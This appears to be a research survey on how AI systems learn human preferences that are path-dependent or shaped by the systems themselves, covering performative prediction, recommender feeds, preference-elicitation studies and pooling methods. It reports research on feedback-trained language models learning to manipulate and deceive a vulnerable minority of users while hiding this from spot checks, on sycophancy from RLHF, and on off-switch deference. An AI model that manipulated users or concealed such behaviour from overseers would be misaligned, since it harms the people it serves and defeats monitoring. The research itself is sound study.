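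Researchers would also struggle to check whether the simulation was as good as the developer claimed. The real city has only one history, and either outcome is consistent with a forecast of even odds. They would have to collect many forecasts and see whether outcomes given an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time. Past events are a poor test, because a language model may have read about them. Peng and colleagues found that their twins showed a strong preference for the default option in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the classic result was in the training data. A model that reran the publication of the first Harry Potter book might make it a bestseller every time because it had learned that the book became one.

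## What if the system changes the preferences it learns?

Support for delivery robots in the simulated city settled at either 85% or 15%, and no forecaster could predict which. But a trusted forecaster might be able to determine the outcome. If the city announced that 85% of residents would come to support the robots, people might respond as they did to early votes in the parallel worlds, and the announcement could help bring about that result. A system that learns preferences can have the same effect whenever people see its predictions or it acts on them, in which case the preferences it records partly reflect its own influence.

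### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The economist Oskar Morgenstern saw this problem in 1928. He argued that nobody could reliably forecast the economy in public, because people would react to any forecast with enough authority and so change the outcome. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can account for the reaction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) sets out this reply with a response function $R$, where $R(p)$ is the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast $p$. A published forecast comes true if $R(p) = p$.

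Suppose 45% of voters would support a proposal if nobody published a forecast, but publishing a forecast of $p$ draws support towards $p$, so that the share in favour becomes $R(p) = 20\% + 0.5p$.

| Published forecast | Actual support |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50% |
| 45% | 42.5% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 30% |

A forecaster who privately expected 45% would be right until they published it. If they published 40% instead, it would come true.

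Simon's argument shows that such a forecast exists whenever $R$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both from 0% to 100%, forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal. The curve for $R$ starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

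The forecaster still has to find the right number. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this requires knowing how people will react to the forecast, including how much they will believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in his model of a market under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

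Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, has since removed some of these obstacles by proving that an algorithm can learn from experience to make accurate public forecasts, without knowing $R$ and even if $R$ jumps. For example, suppose the outcome is always one point above the forecast up to 50%, and one point below it after that. No single forecast comes true. But a forecaster who publishes 50% half of the time and slightly more than 50% the other half will see outcomes of about 51% and 49%, and be right on average. The algorithm needs many rounds of forecasts and outcomes, so it suits a website better than a city that will introduce robots only once.

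Several different forecasts might also each come true if announced. If people respond to a forecast as they respond to popularity on the earlier S-shaped curve, with $b = 4$, forecasts of about 1%, 60% and 96% would each be right. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one of them, but the choice determines the outcome. Palacio-Vera reaches a similar conclusion about situations such as bank runs, where people do whatever they expect others to do. In his model, a public forecast that everyone believes can come true even when no correct private forecast is possible. A forecast can therefore make an unpredictable outcome predictable by influencing people, but its success is then little evidence of what they wanted beforehand.

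### Accurate predictions that serve people badly

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Ordinary training looks for the model settings $\theta$ that give the smallest error on a fixed body of data. In performative prediction, the data depend on which model is in use. If $D(\theta)$ is the data that result from using a model with settings $\theta$, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is its error on a case $Z$, there are two ways to define the best model:

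$$\text{stable:}\quad \theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\, E_{Z \sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(Z;\theta) \qquad\quad \text{optimal:}\quad \theta_O = \arg\min_{\theta}\, E_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A stable model has the smallest error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data wouldn't change it. An optimal model has the smallest error when we judge each model on the data that its own use would produce.

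Developers often reach a stable model by retraining. In the voting example, a forecaster who publishes a forecast of 60% sees a result of 50%, publishes 50%, sees 45%, and gradually approaches 40%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if people react weakly enough to the model and the error function has a suitable shape. If people react more strongly, retraining may never converge. For example, if $R(p) = 90\% - p$, a forecast of 60% leads to a result of 30%, and a forecast of 30% leads back to 60%.

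But a stable model can still be bad for the people it is about. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose 10% of similar applicants would default at the ordinary rate and 25% at the high rate. A model that predicts 25% leads the bank to charge the high rate, and 25% default, while a model that predicts 10% leads it to charge the ordinary rate, and 10% default. Both models are stable and accurate, but the applicants are much better off with the second. A bank using the first doesn't see what would have happened at the ordinary rate, so retraining gives it no reason to change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

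An optimal model doesn't solve the problem, because its goal is still to predict accurately. Imagine a site that predicts the chance $q$ that a certain group of viewers will like a kind of video. The site promotes the video more when $q$ is higher, and the promotion makes people like it more, so the share who end up liking it is $60\% + 0.2q$. (This is a version of a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues.)

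| Prediction | Share who like the video | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The stable prediction is 75%, which exactly matches the share of viewers who will like the video. Predicting 83% exaggerates that share but has a smaller error, because it pushes viewers towards agreeing with each other, which makes each of them easier to predict.

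Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two effects, which they call learning and steering. If the site moves from 75% to 83%, its predictions fit its existing viewers worse, and the error rises by 0.007. But the viewers then change, which lowers the error by 0.011. A site that minimizes only its total error will make the move. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is typical. Under fairly mild assumptions, the prediction with the best accuracy score is almost never one that comes true.

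Perdomo's example with the jump at 50% is more extreme. Forecasts of around 50% are right on average but have a squared error of 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% for a coin toss. The event happens 1% of the time if the forecast is 0% and 99% of the time if it is 100%, so either forecast has an error of only 0.01. A system that scored forecasts by squared error could therefore reduce its error equally well by pushing people towards the event or away from it, whatever they wanted. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, also found cases where retraining leads to the stable model with the largest possible error.

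People sometimes make predictions that they hope will turn out wrong. A doctor who predicts that a patient will fall ill, for example, hopes that treatment will prevent the illness. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) therefore distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire to bring about a particular outcome. A value-learning system needs information about which outcomes are worth bringing about, which an accuracy score can't provide.

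### Do real systems change what people think?

The strength of these effects depends on how much a system can influence people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this influence called performative power. For each change a company could make to its system, they consider how differently each person would act with and without the change, and average that difference over everyone. Performative power is the largest of these averages. An experiment that tests one such change gives a lower bound on it.

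*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to one of two feeds for about seven weeks. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts and added some from accounts they didn't follow. The table shows results for people who used the chronological feed before the experiment.

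| | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Across all the questions on policy and current events, switching to the algorithm shifted opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The algorithm had no significant effect on which party people identified with or on how much more warmly they felt towards one party than the other.

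People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in opinion. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm had already changed whom people followed. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who hadn't, and turning the algorithm off wouldn't remove those posts.

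This explanation is plausible but not certain. The researchers couldn't randomise which feed people had used beforehand, and those who chose the chronological feed may have differed in ways the survey missed. The researchers also measured these opinions only once, at the end of the seven weeks, so we don't know how long the change lasted.

Other experiments have found no detectable effect. An earlier study with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 election, without any detectable change in political attitudes. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, this is because turning an algorithm off doesn't undo the influence it has already had. That can't explain the results of *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, in which Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed people more partisan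 recommendations on a site that imitated YouTube and found no detectable polarising effect in the short term. Effects evidently depend on the platform, the content, the length of exposure and which opinions researchers measure.

A system may also learn from changes that it or its owners caused. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that sent users sleep reminders to discourage late-night viewing. In a large field experiment, the reminders raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. The recommender had learned from the extra viewing and changed what it showed people, which reinforced the habit. People can watch more of something without wanting to, so the increase doesn't prove that anyone's preferences had changed. A developer who looked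 only at the viewing data might still conclude that users wanted more videos at night.

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Some discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it, while others discussed an unrelated subject. The discussions of the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This was a change in belief, but beliefs affect what people want. Someone who stops thinking that a vaccine is part of a plot may decide to have it.

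None of these experiments shows a system that changed people because that earned it a higher reward. The influence may have been a side effect or something the researchers asked for.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues examine when a system would have a reason to change people. Standard reinforcement learning uses one reward function throughout. In their model, a person has a "cognitive state" $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge events. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. (This $\theta$ describes the person, whereas the $\theta$ in performative prediction describes the model.) The system's actions can change both the outside world and the person's state, so an action can be bad by the person's current reward function but good by the one they would have afterwards.

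In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them, and the first one he sees is worth −100 to him. But it also converts him, and each one after that is worth +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. Over $n$ steps, a system that always shows him conspiracy theories earns

$$-100 + 100(n-1) = 100(n-2)$$

If doing nothing is worth 0, converting Bob is worse over one step, equal over two, and better over any longer period. After ten steps, his total is +800. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will therefore convert him, although the original Bob wouldn't want this even if he knew he would enjoy it later.

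Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning pursue roughly this goal. Their reward usually comes from clicks and other engagement, which depend on the user's state at the time. The system only has to learn that some sequences of actions lead to more clicks, which requires no concept of persuasion.

They also proved a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be reversed. If the system can give the person more satisfaction per step after the change than it ever could before, then changing the person always increases total satisfaction over a long enough period. For example, a change that loses 1,000 at first and then gains 1 per step would be worthwhile for a system that plans more than 1,000 steps ahead.

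A shorter planning horizon removes this incentive but can create others. A system that considers only the next click may show people misleading headlines, even if they later lose trust in the site and click less. A longer horizon would include those lost clicks, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably prevents unwanted influence.

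### Freezing preferences in place

Learning Bob's preferences at the start and sticking to them works if he dislikes conspiracy theories at that point, because the system then leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him such content. If he loses interest by chance, it will convert him again, because it still evaluates everything by his first reward function. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

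Asking Bob again from time to time may not help. While the system keeps him converted, he will keep saying that he wants more conspiracy theories. His answers would hardly vary, so they would pass the retest described earlier. In performative prediction terms, Bob and the system have reached a stable point, where new data give the developers no reason to change the model.

Serving someone's initial preferences can also make their later self unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one. But once he lives as a poet, he hates it, and each further step is worth −10 to him. An assistant that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him anyway. The assistant doesn't aim to change Derek's preferences,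 but it does so by leading him to live as a poet.

### Eight answers to whose preferences count

If a person's possible reward functions imply different best courses of action, somebody has to decide which functions matter. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Converts Bob over any period longer than two steps |
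| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Counts any change as a success if it leaves them satisfied |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Locks in early preferences or makes the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Can't help them improve on that, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, as long as the system leaves the natural course of their preferences alone | Often permits only inaction |
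| Myopic reward | The person now, looking only one step ahead | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that somebody has chosen as correct | Requires a contestable choice, and can still lead away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version that the person could become | A single objection can rule out everything but inaction |

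They see ordinary RLHF for language models as close to the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after they have read it. If flattery, a confident tone or missing information leaves a rater more satisfied, training rewards it. This fits researchers' finding that language models are sycophantic, often telling users what they want to hear.

The last objective, ParetoUD, is the most cautious attempt to allow good influence. Its first requirement is "unambiguous desirability", which means that every version of the person must find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. If $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward that version $\theta$ expects from the system's plan $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is the plan of doing nothing, the condition is

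$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_0) \quad \text{for every version } \theta \text{ the person could become}$$

Among the plans that pass, the system must choose one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another.

Suppose a tutor offers to teach a student Spanish. If the student's present self values the lessons at +5 and their fluent future self values them at +50, both compared with no lessons, the tutor can go ahead. But if the student could also become a keen footballer who regrets the time spent indoors and values the lessons at −1, the rule forbids them, even if nobody expects the student to become that person. In Bob's case, the only plan the rule allows is to do nothing.

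The unanimity rule has an advantage that the table doesn't show. Under it, each version of Bob only has to compare two plans by his own standards. Real-time reward adds the original Bob's −100 to the converted Bob's +100s, which assumes that we can measure the satisfaction of two quite different people on the same scale. However, the unanimity rule gives doing nothing a special status, and Carroll and colleagues admit that "doing nothing" can be hard to define. If someone has relied on a feed for years, doing nothing could mean leaving the feed as it is or switching it off.

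They also suggest applying the model to a whole society whose collective preferences change. The unanimity rule would then be very restrictive when preferences are path-dependent. The city could come to support delivery robots, or it could come to oppose them and wish they had never been introduced. A system that needed both possible versions of the city to agree could never introduce the robots. It would also have had to reject many changes that most people now welcome, if some possible version of society would have objected.

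The comparison shows a fault in each of eight objectives but does not prove that no good objective exists. The examples are deliberately simple, and the researchers assume that the system already knows every reward function and how each action would change it. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. That seems right for the question of whose judgement should count, but a system uncertain about its effects on people would have further reasons for caution, which these examples leave out.

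In a 2025 paper, Marcus Williams, Carroll and others tested the incentive with language models and simulated users. They trained the models to get positive feedback, as a company might do with a thumbs-up button, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a small random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, but the experiment shows that the incentive in Bob's example can affect what a model learns.

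### Which influence is legitimate?

Most people would object to what the system does to Bob, but the numbers alone can't explain why. Suppose Bob hates exercise instead. His first class is worth −100, each later class is worth +100 because he has come to enjoy it, and if he stops going, he soon hates it again. The mathematics is identical, but many people would be glad if an assistant talked him into going. Carroll and colleagues also argue that changing only the story can make the same influence look desirable.

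One possible test is whether the person agreed to the change beforehand. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls the effort to acquire a value one doesn't yet fully have "aspiration", as when someone takes a class to learn to love classical music. An assistant that helps with this is doing what the person asked. But requiring prior agreement would rule out persuading Bob to exercise if he had never wanted to like it. It also wouldn't protect Derek, who would have agreed to become a poet.

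Asking the person afterwards is a worse test on its own because, after being converted, Bob approves of the change. A system would pass this test more easily the more completely it changed the person.

Another approach is to judge a change by how it came about. We might accept it if the system gave accurate information, was open about its aims and left the person free to stop. By this standard, a chatbot that argues with someone about the evidence for a conspiracy theory is more acceptable than a feed that quietly reorders what they see. The standard also explains why we would object if an assistant got Bob to exercise by lying about his health. But a system can mislead someone by carefully selecting true facts, and the person can't easily tell what it left out.

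Comparing the person with who they would have become without the system doesn't settle the matter either. Advertising, other people's choices and the accidents described in this report would still have shaped them. If Bob's friends would have turned him into a conspiracy theorist, a system that persuaded him otherwise would change his natural course, perhaps for the better.

Carroll and colleagues' model can't express most of these distinctions, because its reward functions score what happens while the person is in a given state, not the change from one state to another. The researchers suggest scoring those changes too. Bob could then object to a system that tricked him into a new opinion but welcome one that gave him good reasons for it. The system would have to learn these preferences too, and it might be able to change them.

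## What can a system serve when preferences are unsettled?

Carroll and colleagues found a fault in each of eight ways to decide whose judgement should count, but a system still has to act while that question is open. Researchers have proposed that it could follow the wishes people would reach after reflection, keep asking them what they want, represent the range of their views, or obey rules they agree on. These proposals address different problems, so one that handles noisy answers well may not help with a preference that depends on history.

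### Acting only where considered wishes agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. A helpful system that knows this would treat Fred as wanting box B.

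For harder questions, the system would model each person in detail. It would work out what that person would want if they knew more, had more time to think, were more like the person they wish they were, and had grown up further alongside everyone else. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky named three quantities that limit how far a system should rely on an extrapolated wish.

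| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The extrapolated wish is unpredictable | Someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | The wish contradicts itself | Someone won't want a banana if they get one, and will complain if they don't |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to the person today | Short for Fred, who would agree as soon as he saw inside the boxes |

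Spread covers outcomes that depend on chance, on missing information or on calculations too long to carry out. Where spread is high, the system should leave options open and wait for people to decide. It should need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. If spread and muddle become too great, it should ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

Suppose a system forecasts that the city's residents would, on reflection, overwhelmingly support free buses for children, but that support for delivery robots could settle at either 85% or 15%. Under this proposal, it could help with the buses but would neither introduce nor ban the robots.

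Very little may pass this test. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that even someone who eventually learns every relevant fact could end up with different values depending on the order in which they learned them. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist would call it brainwashing before reading it and an insight afterwards. If reflection is path-dependent in this way, the same person could reach different values in parallel worlds, and extrapolating further needn't bring those values back together. The essay *CEV* ends with a similar warning, that "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes". One reader replied that it would be better to find what people agree on first and extrapolate afterwards.

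Yudkowsky accepted that enough spread would defeat the proposal. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the reference website Arbital, replies that if people's extrapolated wishes agree that an AI shouldn't kill them but differ about pizza toppings, the AI can protect them and leave the toppings alone. If they agreed on nothing, the article adds, the designers would probably have chosen a bad method of extrapolation.

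This works well for pizza, because everyone can have their own topping, but less well for robots on a shared pavement, which the city must either allow or not. Waiting also leaves the decision open to chance, since public opinion may settle in the meantime. Nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation, and the language models in the twin studies often failed to predict what people would say the same week, let alone after years of reflection. Arbital therefore describes the proposal as unsuitable for anyone's first attempt at an advanced AI.

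### Asking when unsure

A more modest approach is to ask people. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine succeeds if the person gets what they want, so winning a favourable rating by deception would not count as success.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a very small version. The machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person allow or stop it. If $U$ is the action's value to the person, and $\pi(U)$ is the chance that they allow it, the gain from asking is

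$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}$$

The first term is the expected value of asking. The second is the better of acting at once and doing nothing.

Suppose an assistant is considering whether to rearrange Alice's diary. It thinks there is a 70% chance that this would be worth +10 to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or +4 on average. If Alice always judges correctly, asking is worth 0.7 × 10, or +7, because she would reject the change if it were bad. The assistant should therefore ask unless the interruption would reduce that value by more than 3. The table shows what happens if she sometimes makes the wrong choice.

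| How often Alice chooses wrongly | Value of asking | Value of acting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7 | 4 | Ask |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | Ask |
| 30% | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| 40% | 3 | 4 | Act |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | Act |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, asking Alice helps as long as she makes fewer mistakes than the assistant would by acting on its best guess. In the last row she answers at random, as someone with a non-attitude might, so following her answer leads to more mistakes than acting on that guess.

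A machine's willingness to defer depends on its own uncertainty as well as on the person's judgement. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, if the person is less than fully rational, a machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a machine that is too uncertain would be too inefficient to be useful.

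Until recently, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The player can see the plan of a house, and the assistant has to infer it from what the player builds. On unfamiliar houses, the assistant cut a simulated player's building actions from 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help. The assistant learned from corrections too. When it had built some walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

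But every player had a finished plan to follow. The experiment is good evidence that a machine can discover a goal it can't observe, though it provides no evidence about how to help someone who hasn't yet decided what sort of house they want.

### When the question shapes the answer

People often can't answer a question about their preferences until they have learned more. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI's help. For each of ten features, such as the neckline or the material, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. All of them asked for one or the other at least once. They went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation.

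The researchers then built simulated shoppers who couldn't say what they wanted from a feature until an AI had introduced it in the right way. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a shopper's full preferences at the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had to draw them out over five turns of conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any product category in these conversations.

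These simulated shoppers are easier to help than people whose preferences are constructed, because each shopper has one right item from the start and never changes a preference once it forms. That is closer to Plott's idea of discovering preferences than to Slovic's of constructing them. In the human study, any written preference counted as a success, and the researchers didn't test whether different examples would have led the same person to a different preference. A developer could test this by showing people randomly chosen sets of examples. If people who see expensive sweaters first end up wanting expensive sweaters, the assistant is partly creating the preference it records.

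Asking people about their preferences can also affect how carefully they check the recommendations they get. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations broke a stated requirement. Participants who had answered questions were more satisfied, spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones.

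The questions may not be the only cause, because the recommendations that followed also matched people's answers. Either way, a system that asks questions and then counts every acceptance as a success will overestimate how well it understands people.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) recommends letting people mark an answer as tentative and revise it before a system takes any high-stakes action. An assistant could then act on a tentative answer about tonight's dinner but ask again before acting on one about a pension.

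### Keeping the range of answers

Asking one person doesn't settle what to do when people disagree. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one that half of people love and half hate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trace this to "hidden context", which is anything that affected a rater's choice but isn't in the training data, such as the rater's income, mood or instructions.

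They proved that, with enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, standard training ranks options by their Borda count. For an option $a$ in a set $\mathcal{A}$, this is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

or, roughly, how often $a$ beats the other options on average.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students applying to college. It has to learn whether to mention Pell Grants, which help Americans on low incomes pay for their studies. Suppose the information is worth +10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to the other 80%, who find it a distraction. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2. But 80% of users prefer an answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

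More comparisons wouldn't help, because they don't record how much each person cares. If the information were worth only +2 to the poorer students, its average value would be −0.4, and the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average from comparisons of this kind.

Their alternative gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that $a$ beats $b$ is

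$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a distance on a standard bell curve into a probability. Consistent choices produce narrow ranges, and conflicting ones produce wide ranges.

The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They did not tell the model which standard applied to each pair. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers rather than from hidden context. With the bell-curve version of the method, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the two together. The lower share for the combined data showed that it mixed two standards.

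They also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The table shows results for models trained on the combined data. The last two rows show results for a second version of the method, which allows ranges of any shape. The cautious model rates each reply by a score near the bottom of that reply's range.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Correct about which reply was more helpful |
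|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, used cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Representing the range therefore helped only when the researchers also changed how the model used it. Caution can also be the wrong change. If leaving out the Pell Grant is worth 0 to everyone and mentioning it is worth −1 at worst, a cautious chatbot would still leave it out.

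Other methods keep different groups' preferences separate. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) learns several reward functions and trains a language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. The researchers report that this improved results for minority groups by over 33% without worsening them for the majority. A chatbot trained this way could learn to mention the grant if the method recognised low-income students as a group.

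All these methods describe the people who gave the data. A wide range of scores could come from lasting disagreement, careless answers or two wordings of one question, and a developer has to investigate which. They also cannot show where opinion on the robots might have settled in a parallel world.

### Agreeing on rules instead of outcomes

People who want different things can still agree on how a system should behave. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against trying to align one powerful AI with the combined preferences of humanity. They prefer many systems, each following norms that people have agreed on for its role.

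One objection to pooling ratings is that it confuses what people want to happen with how they think a decision should be made. A teacher may want a favourite pupil to win a prize and still believe that the examiner should mark all the papers by the same standard. If developers ask only which result the teacher prefers, they will wrongly conclude that an AI examiner should favour that pupil.

This approach needs much less agreement. Residents who are divided over delivery robots might all accept that the robots must give way to wheelchairs, that the operator must pay for any injuries, and that the council should decide by a public vote. Applying these rules doesn't require predicting which side will win.

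Norms can depend on chance as well. Some countries drive on the left and others on the right, largely through accidents of history. That does little harm, because drivers mainly need everyone to follow the same rule. A norm that people follow only because they fear punishment is more worrying, because an AI that learned norms from behaviour couldn't distinguish it from a convention like driving on the left.

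Agreement is also hard to define. If every affected person must actually consent, one objector can block a rule that everyone else needs. If it is enough that reasonable people would consent, someone has to work out what they would accept, which raises some of the same difficulties as extrapolation. Broad rules also leave many decisions open. Residents may agree that robots should be "safe" and then disagree about whether 6 kilometres an hour is safe.

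### Talking it over first

Deliberation might give a system more settled views to learn from than people's first reactions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported experiments with 5,734 participants. People in small groups wrote their opinions on a political or social question. A language model drafted a statement intended to win the whole group's support, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators. Many also changed their views, and groups tended to move closer to a shared position.

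Those results concern agreement within groups. Whether separate groups reach the same conclusion matters just as much for a value-learning system, and convergence within each group doesn't guarantee that they will. In Ariely and colleagues' auctions, bids converged within each group, but groups with different starting numbers stayed far apart.

Small groups can also differ because of who is in them. Suppose 60% of the public supports a proposal and a city draws groups of five at random. About 32% of the groups will start with a majority against it, and two groups will start with opposite majorities 43% of the time. If discussion then draws everyone towards their group's majority, those two groups will reach firm and contradictory conclusions. With 101 people in each group, only about 2% of groups would start with a majority against the proposal.

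A city could test whether arguments are driving a group's answer by giving many groups the same question and information and keeping them apart. If groups that began with different majorities moved towards the same answer, the arguments would probably be responsible. If each group strengthened its initial majority, a system should treat the result as one of several that could have occurred.

### Judging before seeing the count

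A simpler protection against path dependence is to collect people's own judgements before showing them what is popular. Music Lab did this with its independent group, for songs that already existed. But popularity can also affect what people make next, and so which options are available later.

*Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 128 isolated markets, each starting from one black-and-white picture of 256 pixels. At each of 60 steps, a new participant looked at up to 12 recent pictures, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 of its pixels, and added the result to the market. Participants tried to make pictures that later participants would choose. In half of the markets, they could see how often earlier participants had chosen each picture. Of the 2,015 people in the study, 1,008 made pictures and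 the rest rated or labelled them.

| | Counts hidden | Counts visible |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels that differed between two pictures in a market, on average | 19.1% | 16.5% |
| Inequality of success (Gini coefficient) | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Choices that followed popularity | 5.1% | 26.3% |
| Choices based on the picture itself | 48.9% | 44.8% |
| Choices that looked random | 43.0% | 25.7% |
| Edits that turned a picture into something fundamentally different | 25% | 22% |

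The three rows about choices are estimates from a statistical model. In that model, choices based on the counts mainly replaced random ones, and the fall in choices based on the picture itself wasn't significant. Popularity seems to have guided people most when they had no strong reason to prefer one picture, which is also when an early accident can most easily decide the winner.

For the first 48 steps, independent raters found the pictures from markets with visible counts less attractive and less creative. The difference then shrank and may have reversed, though the evidence for that is weak ($p = 0.14$). Gautheron and colleagues suggest that bold changes help while the pictures are still poor but tend to spoil them once they are good.

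Participants were trying to attract later choices, so the effect may be smaller among people who draw for pleasure. The experiment also didn't measure whether identical markets produced different winners. But it does show a loss that a system learning only from choices would miss. People might have preferred a picture that was never made, but the data would contain no sign of this because they never had the chance to choose it.

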